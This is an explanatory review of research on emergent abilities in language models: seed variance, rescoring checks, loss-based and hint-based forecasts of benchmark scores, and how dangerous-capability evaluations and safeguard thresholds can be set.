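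A hidden measure is evidence against the idea that the skill appeared without earlier progress, and it might give a warning if someone knew what to measure. Barak doubts that people will often know this in advance. For many real tasks, he writes, they may not know how to break the problem into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it.

### When runs of the same size disagree

A seed is a number that determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues studied how much the seed matters. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

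At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that could handle the longer sums and another that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of successful runs and the average score across all runs generally changed much more gradually.

The following made-up case shows how the same runs can support different stories. Successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%:

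| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, although no single run scores near 39% or 56%. If a developer trains only one model of each size, there is a 54% chance that the results will show a single jump from 5% to 90%. But the jump could come at the second, third or fourth size, depending on luck. A success at the second size would look like a threshold there, even though most runs of that size fail.

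The researchers found a real threshold in their addition experiment. No runs succeeded at the smallest sizes, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when the number of layers was fixed at six. These minimum sizes were smaller than those at which most runs succeeded, so someone reading a chart with one run per size could greatly overestimate how large a model must be to learn the task.

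To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged these values over the sums. The runs still formed two clusters. This score has no cut-off, but one bad digit still determines the score for the whole answer. The result rules out a cut-off as the only cause of the clusters, but it does not show that a digit-by-digit score would produce them too.

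The researchers obtained similar results with language models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random weights and continued its training on news and MMLU questions. When 10% of the new training data came from MMLU, some runs scored almost 0% and others scored 25% or more. The runs' average loss on the test also formed separate clusters. But a model can score 25% on MMLU by guessing, and the runs near zero were failing to answer in the required format. The runs therefore differed mainly in whether they followed the format, and there was much less evidence that they differed in knowledge.

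Their grammar experiment is a better example of a skill that a model either has or lacks. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model must move "does" to the front and leave "doesn't" where it is. The training examples fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one that moves the first auxiliary verb. With one mixture of training data, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

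Differences between runs can even make larger models look worse. Wei cites tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise, and doubts that another metric would make such a curve smooth. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in the average score on a counting task as they widened their models. The successful runs kept improving with width, but the average fell because fewer runs succeeded at the middle widths.

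The models in these experiments were small or only partly retrained, so we don't know how much luck affects the full training of a large model. The paper also sometimes overstates how much other work supports it. It treats 8% of BIG-Bench's apparent jumps as having survived Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism, but that is just the share that occurred under metrics other than exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Du and colleagues' results suggest that luck isn't always important, since their three models of very different sizes all began to improve at about the same loss. But they could easily have missed a rare failure with only three runs.

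### How to examine a suspected jump

These experiments suggest an order for investigating a new jump, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Score the same outputs again. Researchers should choose a gradual score before they see its results, and read some wrong answers to find out whether the smaller models failed only on format. If the new score improves steadily and beats guessing below the jump, the original rule was hiding progress. If it improves only as far as the level of guessing, the models may just be giving less extreme probabilities. A bend at the same place under both scores means that the pass mark is not the whole explanation.

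2. Enlarge the sample. If the smaller models sometimes succeed, and do so more often as they grow, the flat stretch came from a test that was too small. If they fail every one of several thousand questions that they cannot guess, rare successes are still possible, but an ordinary test has not missed a substantial skill.

3. Add model sizes between the two on either side of the jump. If the new models score in between, the gap in the chart made the rise look more abrupt than it was. If the whole rise still happens between two models of nearly the same size, it is steep. Checkpoints from one training run are a cheaper substitute, but they show how the ability changes with training and not how it changes with size.

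4. Repeat the training with other seeds, especially just below and just above the jump. If some runs succeed and others fail at both sizes, the apparent threshold depends partly on luck. If nearly all runs fail at one size and succeed at the next, size is a much better explanation. Five runs are too few to be sure: when a fifth of runs succeed, all five will fail about a third of the time. For very large models, researchers may have to settle for smaller versions or partly retrained copies.

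5. Look for progress inside the models. Researchers first need to work out how a successful model does the task, then measure the same mechanism in smaller models or earlier checkpoints. If it grows steadily while every score for the outputs stays flat, the learning was gradual and the change in behaviour was still sudden. If the mechanism is absent until the jump, the skill itself may have appeared abruptly. This is the hardest result to establish, because a smaller model might be making progress by a different method that the measurement doesn't detect.

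## Whether gradual scores can forecast all-or-nothing ones

Rescoring answers and repeating training runs can explain a jump only after the larger model exists. In 2023, Wei argued that a gradual score would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the all-or-nothing score before then, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any gradual score made this possible. He suggested that researchers might use small models to predict a large model's loss, then convert that loss into an exact-match score, though he considered the accuracy of the result an open question.

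### How a small error in loss grows

Wei's suggestion is now known as the two-stage method. The first stage fits a scaling law to the loss of small models and extends it to the size of the planned model. The second stage fits the relationship between loss and the task score, often with an S-shaped curve:

score = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, k sets how steep the rise is, and a and b set the range of scores.

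A made-up example shows how the errors grow. Suppose correct answers are 20 tokens long and the exact-match score equals exp(−20 × loss per token). The largest model tested so far has a loss of 0.4 per token and an exact-match score of 0.03%. Loss is actually proportional to compute to the power of −0.30, but the forecaster estimates the exponent as −0.25 from a few noisy runs.

| Compute compared with the largest tested model | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Predicted exact match | Actual exact match |
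|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.225 | 0.200 | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 100 times | 0.126 | 0.100 | 8% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 0.071 | 0.050 | 24% | 37% |

The predicted loss is off by 0.02 to 0.03 in every row, but the error in exact match grows from less than one point to about twelve. This happens because exact match barely changes with loss when it is near zero, then changes sharply once it starts to climb. Longer answers increase the relative error. For a 100-token answer, the last row's error in loss would make the predicted score an eighth of the actual score.

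*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses simulated runs to show how the first stage loses accuracy. Uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range as the logarithm of the extrapolation distance grows, and uncertainty about the floor widens it further. Poorly tuned small models also make the forecast less accurate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Larger models were easier to tune, so if poor tuning makes the small models do worse than they should, the fitted line will be too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

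The second stage has a separate weakness when all the small models score near zero, because they lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and curves that rise at very different places fit them equally well. This stage also assumes that average loss is enough to determine the task score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes both this assumption and the fixed S-shape as too rigid. It instead uses a neural network to predict later scores from the loss on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores.

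### GPT-4 and the fine-tuning method

OpenAI had made a forecast of this general kind before Wei wrote his post. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of its training compute. It registered the predictions before training finished. The formula was

−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. This closely resembles the law that PassUntil later tested over a much shorter distance.

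The average logarithm of a model's pass rates is a gradual score, but it doesn't determine the percentage of problems the model will solve. Two problems with pass rates of 1% and 100% have the same average logarithm as two with pass rates of 10% each. With one attempt per problem, the model would solve an average of 50.5% of the first pair and 10% of the second.

OpenAI also left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It restricted the formula to problems that every model used in the fit could solve at least once given many attempts. The published chart shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. It doesn't report the size of the errors.

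This was a genuine long-range forecast, and it is still the best known. But it covered problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. Wei was asking about tasks on which the small models' scores show no trend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked on those tasks. They found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, makes scores start to rise in weaker models. More examples move the starting point further. They described the rise with a bent line:

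score = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

L is the loss from the model's original training, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. They then fitted E as a function of the number of fine-tuning examples and extended that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to predict the loss at which the ability will appear without fine-tuning.

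To test it, they used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly available family. They fitted the method to the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or near chance on four benchmarks, and compared the predictions with checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions of E were within 0.1 of the true value. By leaving out more of the later checkpoints, they then measured how far ahead the method worked:

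| Benchmark | Furthest successful prediction, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, on judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These distances are short compared with the gap between GPT-3's two largest models, which differed nearly fourteenfold in training compute. A method with this range could not have predicted the larger model's performance from the smaller one. The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous. In a separate prediction for Meta's LLaMA 2 family on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, Snell and colleagues equated a fall of 0.15 in loss with an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. On that scale, an error of 0.1 would correspond to a two- to threefold difference in model size, although many of their errors were much smaller.

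The researchers chose the bent line to locate where scores start to rise, so the method also doesn't predict how high they will climb afterwards. Nobody can check the APPS prediction unless Meta trains a larger LLaMA 2 on the same data. Still, these results were the first to show that models scoring at chance on a task can help predict when larger models will succeed.

### Predictable benchmarks and unpredictable ones

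Two studies from 2025 reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved along a roughly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or rose suddenly.

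Krajewski and colleagues, by contrast, predicted scores on twelve benchmarks quite accurately with their direct curve from training compute to accuracy, missing by 1.5 percentage points on average. On the same models, the two-stage method missed by 4.4 points with one second-stage curve and 4.7 with another. The researchers blame errors that compound from one stage to the next. They say the two-stage curves often fitted the smaller models better than the direct curve did, but by their own averages the two-stage curves fitted worse, so a poor fit in the second stage may also be responsible.

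Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defined success. Lourie and colleagues asked whether results fell on a line, and classed a steep S-curve as a failure because it is hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that can produce an S-curve. They also excluded models scoring near chance from the fit, which removes the stretch where sudden rises are hardest to predict. The 39% figure therefore doesn't measure how many tasks the best available method could forecast.

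The range of models tested also affects whether a trend is visible. In one set of results that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores on the reading benchmark BoolQ seemed to have no trend only because the models' losses were too similar. A set with a wider range of losses showed the trend clearly.

Other differences are unrelated to range. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one research group's set-up but an erratic one in another's, where the questions had fewer answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse the apparent ranking of training datasets for a task. When Krajewski and colleagues changed their otherwise fixed training recipe, they saw a similar dependence on set-up. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, fell back to chance on mathematics and programming.

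These results support forecasts for models trained with a single, stable recipe, on tasks where the small models already have some success, but they give little reason to trust a curve fitted to someone else's models. On multiple-choice tasks, changes in the probabilities of the wrong options add another source of error.

### Making the task gradual

The newest work deals with near-zero scores by changing the questions. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, kept the all-or-nothing score but gave models varying amounts of help. They tried three kinds of hint:

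- **Truncation:** the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution.
- **Masking:** the prompt includes the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- **Logit mixing:** a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

At a hint level of zero, the test is the original one. As the level rises, so does accuracy, even for models that almost never succeed unaided. The researchers found that extra help acts much like extra scale, so they fitted both together:

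score = max(F, m + (A − m) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute or model size, H is the hint level, and σ is the logistic S-curve. A and m are the curve's upper and lower limits, F is a floor for the weakest models, and the three β values set the curve's position and slopes. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

The hints help because they show where a model is on the curve. If two models both score zero unaided, but one needs half the solution to succeed and the other needs nine tenths, the first is evidently closer to solving the problem alone. Comparing several such models shows how quickly the required help shrinks with scale.

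The main test used Delphi, an openly available series of models trained with one recipe, using between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored only 0.5% to 2% on GSM8K. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to models of up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the score of the largest model, which used a thousand times as much compute as the largest of those. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

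This comes closer than any earlier result to meeting Wei's challenge, since it predicts the all-or-nothing score itself from models near zero. It has several limits:

- The largest Delphi model already existed, so this was a reconstruction and not a forecast registered in advance. There is also only one such model.
- Repeated training runs made a big difference. Averaged over nine choices of which small models to include, the error was 3.3 points with several runs at most sizes and 10.2 with one.
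- Logit mixing needs a suitable stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. When the researchers used a model from the same family as the teacher, as they did for other families, the forecasts were poor.

Truncation and masking need only worked solutions. On Delphi, one method's long-range forecasts were much too high and the other's were much too low, so averaging them worked well partly because their errors cancelled out. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, the average predicted the largest model's score better than the ordinary curve did in 17 of 19 tests. When fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the ordinary curve predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

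### When a gradual score works as a substitute

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, kept the task fixed and looked for better gradual scores. They gave each model an expert's solution and recorded what it predicted at each token. They then calculated 80 measures from these predictions, such as how often the expert's token was the model's top prediction, with more weight on rare words. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

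One study tested 18 models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. A combination of gradual scores ranked the models much as their actual benchmark scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks it had not been fitted to, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate test, the study used early checkpoints to forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of the alternatives.

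Krajewski and colleagues found that loss, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all tracked accuracy closely, and that the choice among them hardly mattered. This seems to contradict the poor result for loss, but their models shared a training recipe and covered a wide range of skill. Patel and colleagues compared models trained in different ways. Such models can have the same loss on web text and very different abilities in mathematics.

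Gradual scores make the worst forecasts when the models perform similarly. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. They ranked the models by the probability each gave to worked solutions, and the ranking was no better than chance. One attempt per problem with hints did as well as about six attempts without them.

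The forecasts differ greatly in distance and in what they predicted:

| Study | What it predicted | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 times | No figure published |
| Snell and colleagues | The loss at which scores begin to rise | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Up to 0.1 in loss |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores already well above chance | Up to 6.7 times | About 2 points |
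| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | 18 times | About half that of other methods |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score, from models near zero | 1,000 times | Up to 3 points |

GSM8K allows a rough comparison. Krajewski and colleagues missed its score by 5.6 points, about a tenth of the actual value. The hinted forecast missed by a similar proportion, three points out of 25.9, although it extrapolated about 150 times as far. So distance alone doesn't explain which forecasts succeed. It seems to matter more whether the small models show some measurable skill on the task itself, and whether the larger model uses the same recipe.

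### Whether dangerous abilities will be foreseeable

Soon after the mirage paper appeared, Stanford HAI published an article that drew a reassuring conclusion from it. Under a heading that called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "foreseeable", the article told readers not to worry about developing such a system by accident. Schaeffer said of AGI, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

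Schaeffer and colleagues say that previously reported emergent abilities might be a mirage, but they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. They also did not forecast a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones, which the reassuring conclusion would require.

The main argument against the optimistic view comes from Barak, who doubts that people can split a complex task into predictable parts before they have solved it. He concludes on his blog, Windows on Theory, that a developer might predict a new model's loss exactly and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

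Lourie, Cho and colleagues later made this argument more precise. They cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss. If so, a developer can use a loss forecast to identify which existing model a new one will resemble. But if no model has yet reached the forecast loss, the developer has no existing model to compare the new one with.

Hints make Barak's objection much weaker for tasks that skilled people can already do, and leave it strongest for the most novel dangers. Evaluators can use hints without splitting a task into parts that each improve predictably, but they need a worked solution. A human expert can write one for a known kind of cyberattack, and evaluators can then measure how much of it a model needs. They have no solution to reveal for a weapon that nobody has designed or an ability that nobody has thought to test.

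### Measuring dangerous abilities below the pass mark

The simplest way to see progress before a model completes a dangerous task is to count the milestones it reaches, as AISI does with the steps of its 32-step simulated attack. Evaluators can also start an agent partway through the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish from there, though they have not tried this on safety tests.

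Suppose an agent gets each step right 85% of the time, any mistake ends the attempt, and errors are independent:

| Steps already done for the agent | Steps left | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 27% |
| 16 | 16 | 7% |
| 0 | 32 | 0.6% |

If an agent made ten attempts from the beginning, all ten would fail about 95% of the time. Ten attempts from step 24 would probably produce two or three successes, and evaluators could use the decline from 27% to 7% to roughly estimate the success rate on the full task. But the estimate would be far too high if one of the early steps was much harder than the rest, because the replay would complete that step for the agent. Evaluators would need to start from several points and test the early steps separately.

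Making many attempts avoids that assumption but can be very expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues put the cost of a single attempt at AISI's test at roughly $3,000 to $5,000 for recent leading models. This is a rough figure, which assumes that each attempt uses its full allowance of 100 million tokens and that all tokens cost the same. At those prices, the number of failures needed to rule out a given success rate with 95% confidence would cost:

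| Success rate to rule out | Failures needed in a row | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $87,000 to $145,000 |
| 1% | About 300 | $0.9 million to $1.5 million |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | $9 million to $15 million |

This makes it impractical to measure very small success rates directly on long agent tasks, though it is still feasible on short questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 4,096 attempts per problem to rank seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME. They suggest that hints could also reduce the number of attempts needed in safety testing, where evaluators need many to estimate rare failures.

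When success rates are small, evaluators must also decide whether to measure average success per attempt or the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. A model that always solves the same 2% of problems does better on single attempts than one with a 1% chance on every problem. But after 50 attempts at each problem, the first has solved only 2% and the second about 39%. Similarly, the order of the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam by average success had almost no relationship to their order when any success in 50 attempts counted.

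For safety, the right choice of score depends on the danger. Someone searching for a software flaw on their own computer can let a model try thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. An attacker inside a monitored network may be caught after the first mistake. A low average score is therefore much more reassuring in the second case.

### How steady progress can cross a threshold suddenly

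Some developers set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A threshold is a pass mark, so it can turn steady progress into a sudden change of status just as exact match can. Suppose the safeguards apply once a model finishes a 32-step attack at least half the time, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Model | Errors per step | Attacks finished | Threshold crossed |
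|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 0.4% | No |
| Second | 8% | 7% | No |
| Third | 4% | 27% | No |
| Fourth | 2% | 52% | Yes |

The error rate falls by the same factor each time, yet the first two models look almost harmless. If the developer released only the second and fourth models, the finish rate would go from 7% to 52% between releases. Delphi shows a real gap of this kind on school mathematics. No model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored more than 2% on GSM8K, and the model trained with 10²³ scored 25.9%. A 10% threshold would have seemed far off until shortly before a model crossed it, unless someone had looked at the scores with hints.

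A model can also cross a threshold without more compute in its original training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, can change its performance substantially, often by bringing out abilities it already had. A forecast based only on compute would miss this. In Snell and colleagues' results, for example, checkpoints that scored at chance with an ordinary prompt did much better after fine-tuning. An evaluator who only prompts such a model could report that it lacks an ability shortly before someone else fine-tunes it and finds that ability. This matters most for models with openly available weights, which anyone with enough computing power can train further.

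The wording of the rule also affects when safeguards are added. A developer might add them once a model has shown that it can do something dangerous, or as soon as tests can no longer rule it out. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the rule applies to any model that might succeed more than 10% of the time, this model needs the safeguards even though it has never succeeded. Ruling out a success rate above 10% at the same confidence level would take 29 straight failures.
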